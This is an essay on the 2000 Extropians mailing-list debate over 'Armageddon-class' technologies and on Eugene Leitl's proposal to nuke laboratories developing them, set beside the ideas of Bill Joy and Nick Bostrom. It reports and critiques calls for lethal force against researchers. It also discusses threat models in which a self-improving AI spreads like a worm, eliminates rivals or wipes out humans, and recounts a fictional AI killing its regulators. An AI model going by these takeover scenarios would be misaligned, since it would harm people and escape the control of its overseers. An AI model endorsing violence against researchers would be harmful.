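# Armageddon-class research: which technologies would justify preventive action against their developers

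## The extropians and the dangers they discussed

An Armageddon-class technology is one that could kill all or most of humanity and that a small group could set off. The chemist Eugene Leitl proposed the category in September 2000, during an argument on the Extropians mailing list over whether some research is so dangerous that it would be right to attack the people who do it. The phrase never became an established term, and Leitl's view was one among several on the list. The participants bluntly debated when, if ever, anyone may use force to stop a technology that does not exist yet, a question that philosophers, lawyers and governments have also had to face.

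### The movement and its list

The extropians were a mostly libertarian branch of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Their name came from "extropy", meant as the opposite of entropy. Max More, a philosopher trained at Oxford and in California, and his friend T.O. Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 with 50 copies. An e-mail list followed in 1991 and a first conference in 1994, according to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000). The list soon became a larger forum for argument than the magazine. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable archive, reports about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years.

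The extropian movement's published principles included "preferring bargaining over battling, and exchange over compulsion". Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several members, thought the vast majority wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. He wrote as a critic of their politics and gave no count, but members addressed one another as if he were right. "We are all free-enterprisers here, I hope", Yudkowsky (2000) wrote in answer to Leitl, adding that they should know better than to propose a system of coercion. A plan to bomb laboratories therefore offended them both because it relied on force and because the people in the laboratories might be their friends.

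According to the Brain Preservation Foundation, Leitl was a senior chemical technologist at 21st Century Medicine and Critical Care Research from October 1998 to October 2000, where his work included designing and carrying out chemical syntheses. His main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 21 and a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky had founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, who helped to fund it, and Sabine Atkins. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives its declared purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly", with a capital F, is a technical term for having goals that stay benevolent towards people.

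Robin Hanson signed his September 2000 posts as an assistant professor of economics at George Mason University. Hal Finney was a programmer who specialised in cryptography and, according to CryptoCoinsNews, the first person to receive a Bitcoin transaction. Samantha Atkins (not Sabine Atkins) was a software engineer. Robert Bradbury worked on the biology of ageing and also devised the "Matrioshka brain", a hypothetical computer that would use nearly all of a star's energy output (Dvorsky 2011, *Remembering Robert Bradbury*).

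Some of these people have since changed sides. In January 2026 Yudkowsky joined More and two other veterans of the list in an online debate. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), written by a self-declared partisan of AI, describes the event. Yudkowsky, who in 2000 had asked the list to trust AI researchers, called for a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that defied it. More replied, in the spirit of the old list, that everyone alive is dying of old age and that advanced AI might prevent this.

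### The technologies

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed building of objects atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). A single machine of that size could make almost nothing, so early proposals relied on machines that first build copies of themselves. If each machine makes one copy per round, one machine becomes about a billion after thirty rounds. This would make manufacturing cheap at any scale, and extropians hoped it would also lead to medicine that could repair a body cell by cell. The same growth would create the danger known as grey goo, in which replicators escape control and consume the biosphere to make more of themselves.

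Yudkowsky claimed on the list to have invented the term "seed AI", which he defined as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The programmers would begin with a program of moderate ability and set it to improve its own design. Each version would be better at making improvements than the last, until the result far exceeded human intelligence. Yudkowsky saw this as the shortest route to everything else the extropians wanted, because a machine cleverer than its makers could work out nanotechnology and the cure for ageing for them. Another member, Rob Harris, asked how anyone would make a program "understand" anything, which was a fair question because the definition depends on that word. Yudkowsky referred him to a design document.

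All this was supposed to lead to the Singularity, but extropians never settled what the word meant. Munafo's *Extropianism* traces it to a remark about technology "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recorded from his talks with John von Neumann. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave the word its modern use. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated it on the list, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that once it existed, further progress would be harder for people to understand than any past advance. He treated everything beyond that as speculation. He distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the change comes abruptly, from a soft one, and ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome. The second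 most likely, in his view, was that there would be no Singularity because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity.

Hanson was unimpressed. Vinge seemed to him to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, while his dramatic opinions about speed stood outside the definition and without a defence. Hanson had a point, and it bears on the later quarrel about force: someone who expects a hard takeoff expects no second chance, and someone who expects a soft one expects years in which to notice trouble. Nor were the dates on offer much help. Munafo describes a figure of about 2027, which extropians reached in the late 1990s by averaging several extrapolations. One of these modelled world population as

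population = C / (K − year)

with C at about 2 × 10¹¹ and K at 2027. The formula gives an infinite population when the year reaches K. No real population can do that, so the date marks only the point by which the formula must have failed.

Uploading is the proposed copying of a human mind into a computer. Extropians prized it as a way to outlive the body. Vinge thought a plain upload would be only weakly superhuman, because it would be the same mind running faster. Leitl wanted uploads to come before AI for a related reason. He thought they would gain strength slowly at first, whereas an AI might be far fitter than humans from the start.

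### Hope and fear in the same people

The extropians were enthusiasts for these inventions, but they discussed destroying the inventors because they took the optimistic claims literally. A machine powerful enough to abolish ageing could do many other things, some of them dangerous. Leitl (2000) gave the example of recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms. It yields drugs and diagnostics but is also useful for making biological weapons, so it could save a girl from leukaemia or infect her with Ebola. He argued that molecular circuitry was similar, because uploading a mind would require it and it would serve equally well for a superhuman AI.

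This was awkward for Leitl, whose chief interest was molecular circuitry. When he mentioned it, Yudkowsky (2000) asked, "Didn't you just say those labs should be nuked?" If the beneficial and lethal technologies share hardware and much of their research, an attacker cannot identify a dangerous laboratory by what it studies. The attacker would have to judge what its staff intend to build and how well they control it.

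Some admired figures in the movement were not sure that the end of humanity would be a loss. Goertzel recounts a 1993 interview in which the roboticist Hans Moravec dismissed worries about the social effects of robots because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel concedes that Moravec was playing devil's advocate. Still, extropians who looked forward to leaving the human form behind could not assume that replacement by machines was the same kind of danger as a plague.

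### Prevention, preemption and relinquishment

Lawyers and strategists divide first strikes into preemptive and preventive ones. A preemptive strike responds to an attack that is about to happen, as when a state hits an army massing on its border. A preventive strike is aimed at a danger that the attacker expects but that is not yet imminent, as when a state bombs a half-built factory because of the weapons it might produce years later. A preemptive strike is much easier to justify as self-defence, since there is little time to try anything else and little doubt about what the other side will do.

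Extropian writers often said "preemptive" when they meant "preventive", which describes coercion or force against a danger that is expected but not imminent. Leitl (2000), for example, spoke in a post of October 1 of a standing procedure to "nuke preemptively" anyone who reached the top of the Armageddon scale, and in the same post he put the candidate technologies several decades off. Even a strike on a laboratory close to success would not have been preemptive in the legal sense, because its staff would not be about to attack anyone. The feared event might well be an accident, on a date that neither they nor the attacker could know.

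Technologies can also be stopped without force, through relinquishment, which the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed earlier in 2000. This means giving up the development of a technology, by consent or under law. Police enforce laws, so relinquishment is not entirely separate from suppression. But researchers subject to a law can learn the rule in advance, contest it in court, and avoid harm by obeying it. A missile strike allows none of this, and it can hit people in countries that never agreed to any ban.

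### The Peacers and the Turing Police

Two novels of 1984 gave the list a shorthand for these alternatives. In Vinge's *The Peace War*, the staff of an American weapons laboratory gain control of the "bobble", an impenetrable spherical field. They seal armies and seats of government inside bobbles, end war between states, and then rule what is left of the world as the Peace Authority. To stay in power, they forbid biological research and high-energy technology and bobble those who defy them. The Peacers are the book's villains, though some of them sincerely believe that the ban protects humanity from a worse war. The heroes are the Tinkers, scattered technicians who secretly keep improving their electronics and finally bring down the Authority with the help of the bobble's inventor.

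Leitl knowingly sided with the Peacers, writing "Colour me Vinge's Peacer, I guess" in a passage that Yudkowsky (2000) quoted back at him in *Eugene's nuclear threat*. To libertarian readers, this was close to volunteering to be the tyrant. Leitl also did not address the practical warning in the comparison. Vinge's Peacers fail because their ban on visible, large-scale technology pushes research into forms they cannot see.

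The Turing Police come from William Gibson's *Neuromancer*. They are an international agency that keeps artificial intelligences from growing beyond set limits, and they can arrest people who help an AI exceed them. Their agents catch the novel's hero doing this, but the AI he is working for kills them and later merges with a second AI into something larger. On the list, the name meant enforced limits on AI research, usually backed by public authority, which was a milder idea than Leitl's.

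Brian Atkins thought such a force unlikely within the next twenty years, and he expected hackers and scientists to be producing AIs by then at the latest. Finney (2000) disagreed. He expected AI to improve slowly and to be sold at each stage, so the public would know the state of the art and argue over it long before any machine surpassed people. If society was more worried than hopeful by then, it "might well see Turing Police enforcing restrictions on AI research". This was a forecast, and Finney did not say he would welcome it. He cited Joy's essay, which he called a "trumpet blast", as evidence that opinion was already turning.

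### Joy's essay and Kaczynski's bombs

Joy was an unlikely person to raise the alarm, since he was chief scientist and co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a long essay published in *Wired* in April 2000, he warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could put mass destruction within reach of individuals, because their products can copy themselves. He dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book on intelligent machines. He was most troubled by a passage written by Theodore Kaczynski, whom the book names only on the next page. Kaczynski argued that people might drift into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide, or else that a small elite would keep control of the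 machines and no longer need everyone else.

Kaczynski, whom the press called the Unabomber, was a former mathematician who spent 17 years sending and planting bombs in a campaign against industrial society. He killed three people and wounded many others, including academics and people in the computer business. One bomb gravely injured the computer scientist David Gelernter, a friend of Joy's, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. The FBI arrested Kaczynski in 1996. Joy called his acts murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but still saw some merit in the reasoning of that one passage. Joy also recalled a novel in which a grieving molecular biologist releases a plague, and remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski had trained in mathematics and not molecular biology.

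By September 2000, anyone who wrote about technology and catastrophe had a recent example in Kaczynski, who had attacked developers because he feared what they would make. He was also Joy's example of the kind of person who must never get hold of what they made. Unlike Kaczynski, Leitl was thinking of nuclear warheads, and so in effect of governments, and he wanted second, third and fourth opinions before anyone fired. But he was writing to people who built the kinds of technology under discussion, or hoped to. Yudkowsky told Leitl that "just saying those words can make life less pleasant for all of us" only four years after Kaczynski's arrest.

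## The September 2000 exchange that named the category

### From worms to warheads

The argument grew out of a thread titled "Why would AI want to be friendly?" List member J. R. Molloy had suggested breeding AIs for good temper by letting the friendliest programs of each generation become the parents of the next. Leitl disagreed on September 27, arguing that the first AI to improve itself in a runaway loop would wipe out every rival and only afterwards branch into different kinds, so a breeder would have no varied population to choose from. Later that day Leitl added that an AI loose on the network might spread by sending altered copies of itself to other machines, much as a computer worm does. Copying is far faster than adding hardware, so the copies would run out of room at once and have to compete for it.

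Two days later a member who signed as CYMM objected that nobody could prevent this. CYMM thought that writing a superhuman AI would be more addictive than heroin, and that society had not even managed to stop people who wrote clumsy viruses. Leitl conceded that complete prevention was impossible, but he hoped that severe penalties and close monitoring of network traffic would at least make trouble rarer. He added that even a stupid worm, if it could truly mutate, might keep the whole net down for good, because a single infected machine could reinfect the others.

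CYMM doubted that force could reach the culprits anyway. It might work against a sovereign state, but no one had tried it on the drug producers of the Andes, and the people writing AI might be 20,000 or so 21-year-olds in dormitories and living rooms. Leitl replied, "No, I would literally nuke individual facilities", provided the threat was convincing, and said that this should be standard procedure for "Armageddon class threats", the first use of the phrase in the exchange. This was a poor answer to CYMM, who had just described people who could work without a dedicated facility.

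Leitl expressed doubts in the same message. CYMM had predicted a dirty, "Vietnam-style" war against people who would defend building a superhuman mind as a religious right, and added that it should be fun for anyone who was into war. Leitl replied that he was not into war, disliked where the logic was leading, and thought there must be a more constructive way out.

Three hours later Yudkowsky replied under a new subject line, "Eugene's nuclear threat". He said there was a better way out, which was to trust whoever proved able to build an AI. Within the hour he posted again to correct his wording and to ask for "no more talk of nuclear threats", but the talk continued. Hanson joined in that afternoon, mainly to attack Yudkowsky's faith in scientists, and the debate went on under several subject lines until October 5.

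By October 1 the two men were weighing the risks of a mistaken strike against those of a mistaken experiment. Leitl had argued that the strike would kill some researchers, while the experiment could kill everyone. Yudkowsky answered that the strike would also be deliberate murder, and that Leitl's rule would let anyone kill the developers of any technology they distrusted. For instance, he said, it would entitle him to kill Leitl on the spot because Leitl might slow down AI in favour of nanotechnology.

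Leitl replied with the harshest position in the exchange. He was "sufficiently not in denial of realpolitik to be cool with that", so long as those deciding were really sure, had avoided haste, and had considered just as carefully what would happen if they did nothing. He wrote that some errors were unavoidable. He did not claim to be exempt from his own rule, and mentioned that he had once worked in an animal research facility and had thought the odds worth the risk, presumably meaning the risk of attack by activists.

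### Leitl's position narrows

Samantha Atkins objected to the whole attitude, which she thought came from fear and was more poisonous than the things Leitl feared. Leitl answered with a much smaller proposal. He agreed that relinquishment could not last and wanted only the "culling of the most dangerous branches" of research, for a limited period, by "the old legislative/executive thing", meaning laws and the governments that enforce them. He wrote this within a day or so of defending the warheads, since Finney was already answering another line of the same message on the morning of October 2. The passage looks like the end point of his thinking because Atkins quoted it on October 5.

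He may have seen no conflict between the two. Governments own the warheads, and a state could in principle pass a law and bomb violators its police could not reach.

Samantha Atkins doubted that anyone could say when the limited period would end. She thought people would remain vulnerable until everyone had a backup of their mind, stored as safely as anyone could imagine. If she was right, Leitl's temporary cull would have to last until uploading became possible, and so would amount to the lasting relinquishment he had just called unworkable. She also thought that culling research without popular support or a clear idea of where people wanted to go would itself be dangerous.

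Brian Atkins made a more practical complaint to Leitl, that the discussion was going nowhere because no Turing Police existed and none was developing. "Perhaps there should be one", Leitl replied, in a message that Atkins quoted on October 2. But Leitl said he would not campaign for such controls, because he was no good at politics and did not expect the threat to become relevant for two or three decades.

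Leitl asked Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky to reassess their own project, especially if they meant to use evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program through random variation and selection. He worried that they might end up with something other than what they were trying to build. He made the request politely, although they openly intended to build a seed AI and he had recommended nuclear strikes on dangerous laboratories three days earlier.

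Brian Atkins replied that the Singularity Institute had no plans at that point to use evolutionary methods and should be "the least of your worries". Yudkowsky replied that his team would not have to decide in ignorance, because it could watch the AI at length first. He wanted to see the AI handle ambiguous cases reasonably and keep its goals through at least one unaided change to its own philosophy or design. If it became clearly more altruistic than its programmers, and wiser about what altruism required, he saw no reason to hold back.

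Yudkowsky was by now confused about what Leitl believed, but as far as he could tell, Leitl expected AI, nanotechnology and uploading all to end in disaster. James Rogers, another member, offered an interpretation, which Brian Atkins quoted in a new thread called "Let's hear Eugene's ideas". Rogers thought the real worry was carelessness at the moment of release. To him, most AI researchers seemed to plan the development in detail and then just switch the AI on. He wanted them to prepare as an army would, with many contingency plans, and to limit the AI's computing resources until those plans were in place. Atkins denied that his institute intended anything so careless and asked for realistic suggestions.

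Leitl gave the fullest statement of his position in his answer, a long post of October 3. Primates, he wrote, have an instinct to pull a tail before checking whether a tiger is attached. This once made sense because the group gained from exploration even if a few members died, but it becomes dangerous when a few technologies can turn one person's small decision into a planet-wide event. He concluded that society had to restrain its curiosity during a risky period, using established methods for managing hazardous projects and existing ways of dealing with people who break rules. He warned that this would be "nasty, violent and responsible".

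He then set limits on it. He argued that because the new technologies are easy to hide, enforcement soon "breaks more than it accomplishes" and provokes people to rebel, and he did not want to go that far. He opposed any regulation of AI while it remained well below the threat threshold, and thought people should push the technology further as long as it did not end humanity. He looked to the professionals in each field for the actual rules, and gave early credit to Foresight, the nanotechnology institute that Drexler had co-founded.

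He admitted that the remaining aim was partial. "We can't contain even most of it", he wrote, but one could reduce the number of "potential apocalyptic nuclei". The image comes from chemistry, where a crystal grows from a tiny nucleus and a liquid with fewer nuclei is less likely to freeze in a given time. An apocalyptic nucleus would be a project from which a runaway process could start. Leitl had already hoped to lower the risk by "reducing nucleation frequency" on September 29, in the same message in which he wrote of nuking facilities. On October 3 the aim was the same, but the nuclear strike no longer appeared.

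Some arithmetic shows why partial containment might still be worth having. If N projects each have an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose, hypothetically, that each project has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. With a hundred projects, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. If police stopped all but twenty of them, it would fall to 18%. But if new projects keep starting, even at a reduced rate, the total risk climbs towards certainty. Leitl's policy could delay a catastrophe, but it made sense only if something else would end the danger in the meantime.

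Yudkowsky raised this gap in a short reply a couple of hours later, asking what Leitl would count as a win. Once nanotechnology, AI and uploading were all illegal, he asked, how would anyone get through the tight spot, and where would they be afterwards? The question was a little unfair, since Leitl had not proposed to outlaw all three, but he still owed an answer.

In a passage that Finney quoted on October 4, Leitl imagined humanity generally moving into uploaded form, after which "all restrictions are lifted". Those who refused to upload would be left powerless and vulnerable. Finney could not see why Leitl would forbid people to enhance themselves while most were still flesh and blood, but permit it once most had the option of uploading. Presumably Leitl feared the gap between the first enhanced minds and everyone else, which would be smaller if everyone could begin together. But his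 plan required people to develop uploading, and the dual-use circuitry behind it, while the restrictions were still in force.

The participants never settled this. On October 4 Leitl proposed that he and Yudkowsky agree to disagree, and hoped that both of them were wrong and the situation was less serious than it looked. The discussion had meanwhile moved to whether a superhuman successor to humanity would be a bad thing at all. Samantha Atkins called the end of humanity "as bad as it gets". Hanson replied that anyone who values things for reasons other than their human DNA could in principle prefer AIs to people. Leitl argued that if AIs grew slowly, it would make sense for them to return human kindness, but if they grew fast, people would be mere scaffolding for them to reabsorb. On October 5 he recommended caution until someone knew which it would be.

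### How serious the proposal was

There are good reasons to read the nuclear strikes as a thought experiment. In his post of October 1, Leitl was thankful that nobody on the list was in charge, and he took this as a reason to speak freely, since nothing was yet at stake if the discussion failed. He did not want to rule out a solution because it was unpopular, and he promised to drop the idea if it turned out to be stupid. He was also joking in places, as when he condemned the developers of grey goo and added "there goes that warhead".

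But he had also chosen the word "literally", and when Yudkowsky called the policy murder, he accepted the consequence rather than treating the case as hypothetical. He promised to drop the idea if it was stupid, but said he could not yet see why it was. In the message that Brian Atkins quoted on October 2, he wrote that the logic had driven him to "a position I formerly wouldn't dream to hold".

It is unclear which position he meant. He made the remark shortly after suggesting that there should perhaps be a Turing Police, in reply to someone who described his aim as "temporary relinquishment". Because the list was full of libertarians, he may have been more surprised to find himself in favour of policing research than in favour of bombing it. Either way, he was reporting a change of mind, which he would have had no reason to do if he were only playing devil's advocate.

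Most plausibly, Leitl sincerely held the principle but had no plan to act on it. He believed that whoever controlled the weapons should be ready to destroy a laboratory if the threat was convincing enough. He named no target, did not expect a strike to be needed for decades, and declined even to campaign for a law. In his long post of October 3, he neither repeated nor withdrew his call for strikes.

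### The argument in six premises

Leitl never set out his reasoning in order, and he scattered the parts over a week of quick replies to different people. Put together in its strongest form, the case for attacking the developers of a technology needs six premises:

1. One can define a class of technologies that could kill all or most of humanity and that a small group could set off.
2. Some research, under way or foreseeable, belongs to this class.
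3. Someone can know well enough, before the disaster, that a particular project poses such a threat.
4. The stakes outweigh the deaths of the researchers.
5. Someone is entitled to make this judgement and act on it.
6. Force would work, and nothing milder would.

Finney came closest to making such a list at the time, though only for AI. He wrote that getting from an AI project to the catastrophe Leitl feared requires five assumptions: that the method will produce an AI, that the AI will not get stuck while improving itself, that it will want to wipe out humans, that it will succeed, and that this would be bad. The first four fall under premise 2, so even for a single technology, that premise depends on four separate claims. The last belongs to premise 4.

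The case for force fails if any of the six premises is false, but a person who accepts the first five and rejects the sixth still has grounds for laws, inspections or professional rules. Leitl had mostly come to this position by October 3, when he warned against heavy enforcement and hoped that researchers would regulate themselves. The following sections cover the premises in turn.

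## What puts a technology in the category

Leitl added conditions for the Armageddon class one at a time as other members of the list challenged him, first during the argument of 2000 and again in January 2001, when a television item about Bill Joy revived the subject. He never wrote out a definition, and he changed at least one condition, but together the conditions make a usable definition.

### Leitl's conditions

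The basic condition is how many people the technology could kill. Leitl asked Samantha Atkins what could be more poisonous than the "death of all or most human beings", a line that Finney quoted on October 2. With about six billion people alive in 2000, "all or most" covers anything from a little over three billion deaths to extinction, so whether nuclear war qualifies depends on where in that range the threshold is.

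Leitl also cared about how little it would take to cause those deaths. In his post of October 3, he worried about a very few technologies that "amplify microscopic decisions to macroscale". He admitted that weapons of mass destruction arguably did this already, but he thought the effort of soaking a landscape in VX, a nerve agent, or delivering a hydrogen bomb to a city could "hardly be called microscopic". It takes factories, crews and a chain of willing people. He called the Cuban missile crisis a close shave, but thought humanity might be through the worst of the arms race. Future technologies worried him more because they would not need that effort.

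He described these technologies as specific and easy to identify. They need to be, since a category that included half of chemistry would be useless for deciding whom to stop. Yet later in the same post he called the new threats "low-profile". The two remarks are consistent if he meant that the dangerous kinds of machine are easy to name but the people building them are hard to find. In that case, the definition would identify which subjects to worry about, but finding the projects would take further work.

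The developer also had to be serious. Leitl stressed the word "credible" when he condemned the makers of grey goo on October 1, and two days earlier he had asked for a "convincing threat". He never explained how to recognise credibility, but his remarks on AI suggest that he meant ability more than intention. He saw traces of robust, adaptive machine intelligence only in academic artificial-life laboratories, whose work he called "absolutely innocuous". He thought people were more or less safe as long as nobody tried to get near human scale with evolutionary methods. His request to the Singularity Institute may have been so polite because the institute did not yet have the means to build the machine it planned.

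Waiting for ability is risky because the ability may arrive late and all at once. Joy observed that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, had a large and difficult last step, the Trinity test of 1945. He thought self-replicating technologies might not have such a step, and that the breakthrough could come as suddenly as the cloning of a mammal had. An outsider would then have very little time to act between the threat becoming convincing and becoming impossible to stop.

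Yudkowsky tried to show that Leitl's rule had no limits. If Leitl was right, Yudkowsky wrote, the activists who destroyed genetically modified crops were doing nothing immoral, and their only fault was not bombing the headquarters of Monsanto, which developed such crops. Leitl replied that he did not "subscribe to the killer tomato theory". He thought the worst possible damage was far below the Armageddon scale, unless someone began altering rhinoviruses, which cause the common cold, in a biological weapons laboratory.

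This answers the example but only part of the objection. Leitl's rule sets a minimum for the harm, so disliking a technology is not enough to justify attacking it. But someone has to estimate the worst case, and the activists would have estimated it differently than Leitl.

### Why he left out the hydrogen bomb

Leitl gave his clearest criteria in January 2001, replying to S. J. Van Sickle, who had asked when anyone had ever used nuclear weapons by mistake. Van Sickle expected people to take more care as the possible consequences grew worse. Leitl answered that nuclear weapons are large, require rare elements and costly infrastructure, and do not copy themselves. Molecular weapons would be microscopic, would be made of elements found everywhere, and would copy themselves, so even a tiny release could easily become irreversible. He thought governments could control fissile material quite easily,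 would have much more difficulty with a kit for designing viruses, and would have no chance with nanotechnology, which would spread the means of its own production.

In the same message he said that even massive use of nuclear weapons would not be Armageddon class. He expected "Gdeaths", meaning billions of deaths, but no "sustainable kill", because some people would survive and the species would continue. Others on the list had also ranked nanotechnology above nuclear weapons. In January 1999, one member had argued that it was far more destructive and that a country could develop it with less visible warning.

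The next day Leitl left readers to finish a calculation in which 10,000 warheads each produce 100 kilograms of radioactive cobalt-60 and the fallout spreads evenly over the Earth. The total would be a million kilograms, or about two micrograms per square metre. By a rough estimate, that much cobalt-60 would expose a person living outdoors to several sieverts in the first year, a dose that could kill. Leitl thought his figure of 100 kilograms was probably ten times too high, and real fallout would be patchy, decay over the years, and not reach people in good shelters. Even so, his arithmetic does not prove that humanity would survive.

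His stronger point was that exterminating higher life with nuclear weapons would be "a major long-term project for humanity", whereas with molecular weapons it might take "a single micron sized machine". If such a machine had the density of water, it would weigh about a trillionth of a gram, and the cobalt in his example would weigh 10²¹ times as much.

The January message is hard to reconcile with what he had written in October. A nuclear war might have qualified in October, since billions of deaths could well amount to "most human beings", but in January it did not. He also conceded that nobody knew what molecular weapons would do, and guessed that they would only reach a "dynamic weapon-countermeasure equilibrium", at great cost to anything organic. Because that equilibrium would fall short of extinction, his main example may not meet a standard of lasting extermination. A standard of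 billions of deaths would include nuclear war.

The definition works best when it combines the death toll given in October with the points made in January about ease and irreversibility. It then excludes nuclear weapons because no small group can start a war that would kill most people, so the exclusion doesn't depend on showing that enough people would survive such a war.

### The dispersal test

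In his post of October 1, Leitl described humanity as about six billion eggs in one basket and proposed to spread them over many. He wrote that lasting settlements away from Earth would make people "pretty immune" to extinction by grey goo or biological weapons, but would not protect them against a superintelligence or some unknown discovery in physics, such as a desktop device that produced a gamma-ray burst. He did not explain why, but presumably goo and germs spread blindly through the matter around them, while a superintelligence could find the survivors and go after them. He also imagined a runaway process spreading from star to star, in which case a colony's distance from Earth would only delay its destruction.

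A rough way to compare dangers is to ask whether a self-sufficient colony elsewhere would survive them. This test fits Leitl's remark that runaway AI was "of course worse" than grey goo. But it ranks dangers within the category and does not determine what belongs there, since replicators that consumed the Earth would kill most of humanity even if ten thousand people survived on Mars.

The test also bears on the case for force, because a refuge from goo or plagues would be a peaceful way to save the species, though not most of its members. Leitl wanted to start on one at once and complained that people gave the idea very little priority. His requirements included cheap launches, portable ecosystems and large machines that copy themselves, so his refuge from microscopic replicators would itself depend on replicators.

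Joy had already asked who would take responsibility for the majority of humanity left behind if some people escaped into space. He also asked whether the settlers might take the problem with them, or whether it might follow them later. This second doubt applies even to pathogens, which Leitl thought dispersal could handle. Settlers could carry a disease that has a long phase without symptoms, so the colonies would need strict quarantine as well as distance.

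### Joy's criterion and Bostrom's grid

Joy had published a very similar set of conditions five months before the September argument. He compared the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required closely held information and raw materials that were effectively unavailable, and biological and chemical programmes had tended to be large. The new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them", he wrote, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Unlike a bomb, which goes off only once, one robot can become many, so self-replication would multiply the damage.

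Joy's threshold was mass destruction, which is lower than Leitl's threshold of Armageddon. A lone biologist whose plague killed a few million people would meet only Joy's. Joy also noted, as Leitl did not, that companies seeking profit do most of this research, whereas governments developed the older weapons in their own laboratories. Attacking the developers would therefore mean attacking ordinary businesses.

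But a test based on knowledge alone excludes nuclear arsenals, which Joy, unlike Leitl, thought could cause extinction. He suggested that cutting the world's stock to 100 warheads would remove that threat. A technology can evidently endanger everyone even when it is far out of individuals' reach.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope, intensity and probability, regardless of who causes them. Scope is personal, local or global, and intensity is endurable or terminal. A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom called risks "existential" if they are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would destroy intelligent life that began on Earth or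 "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

This definition includes asteroid strikes and all-out nuclear war, which no small group could set off. Under it, the death toll alone does not determine whether a disaster is existential. A plague that killed 80% of humanity would meet Leitl's condition, but it would not be an existential disaster if the survivors rebuilt. A world government that permanently halted technical progress might kill nobody, yet Bostrom listed it among the existential risks. This complicates the case for suppressing dangerous research, because a broad enough, permanent ban could itself be a catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

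The two definitions also differ in how they treat successors to humanity. Finney distinguished between mindless goo wiping humanity out and an intelligent successor taking its place. Leitl's condition is based on human deaths and does not make this distinction. Bostrom's wording allows for it, since thriving machine descendants of humanity might count as intelligent life that began on Earth.

The only explicit reference to probability in Leitl's or Joy's conditions is Leitl's requirement that a threat be convincing. Bostrom used probability to mean the best estimate people can make with what they know at the time. His example was the first atomic explosion, which some physicists feared might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counted the explosion as an existential risk because the people involved in 1945 could not yet rule it out. According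 to Joy, a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million, and the physicist Edward Teller, whose calculation had started the worry, said he later dismissed the possibility altogether.

This way of treating probability is sensible for deciding which dangers to study but much less comfortable for choosing targets, because a harmless project would belong to the category until somebody finished the calculation showing it was safe.

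### The vulnerable world

In 2001 Leitl asked another doubter how long California would last if people could pick up "$100 nukes at Walmart". Bostrom built a theory around much the same idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). A nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but Bostrom imagined that Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In this scenario, a government would have had to close physics departments and confiscate glass, and the secret would still have leaked. Extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious would then have destroyed many cities.

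Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of them so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys, by default, the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

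- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody opposes.
- No dependable mechanism exists for solving global problems of coordination.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defined devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. In 2000, 15% was about 900 million people. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know what would justify much stronger surveillance and global government, and he thought reasonable people would accept these to prevent something less than the end of humanity. He also described a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the outcome is an existential catastrophe.

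Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In Type-1, or "easy nukes", a technology makes it too easy for individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction. In Type-2a, a technology gives powerful states a reason to use it destructively, for instance because whoever strikes first wins. In Type-2b, a great many people each do a little damage for their own benefit, and the combined damage is disastrous. In Type-0, a technology has a hidden flaw, and its discoverers cause a disaster by accident. Leitl's category overlaps with Type-1 and Type-0. It excludes the other two because they are failures of whole societies, which can't be prevented by attacking a laboratory.

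For easy nukes, Bostrom noted a trade-off between how destructive an incident is and how easy it has to be to cause. Simple arithmetic shows how this works. If one incident kills a fraction d of humanity, the number of incidents that would reach his threshold is roughly

0.15 / d

In the world of 2000, reaching the threshold would have taken one plague that killed 900 million people or about 1,500 explosions that each killed 600,000. By this measure, cheap nuclear warheads on sale to the public would be a black ball. They probably would not qualify under Leitl's conditions, because he judged the isolated use of a nuclear weapon negligible on the scale he cared about. He was considering single events, so his conditions gave him no way to count a long series of smaller ones.

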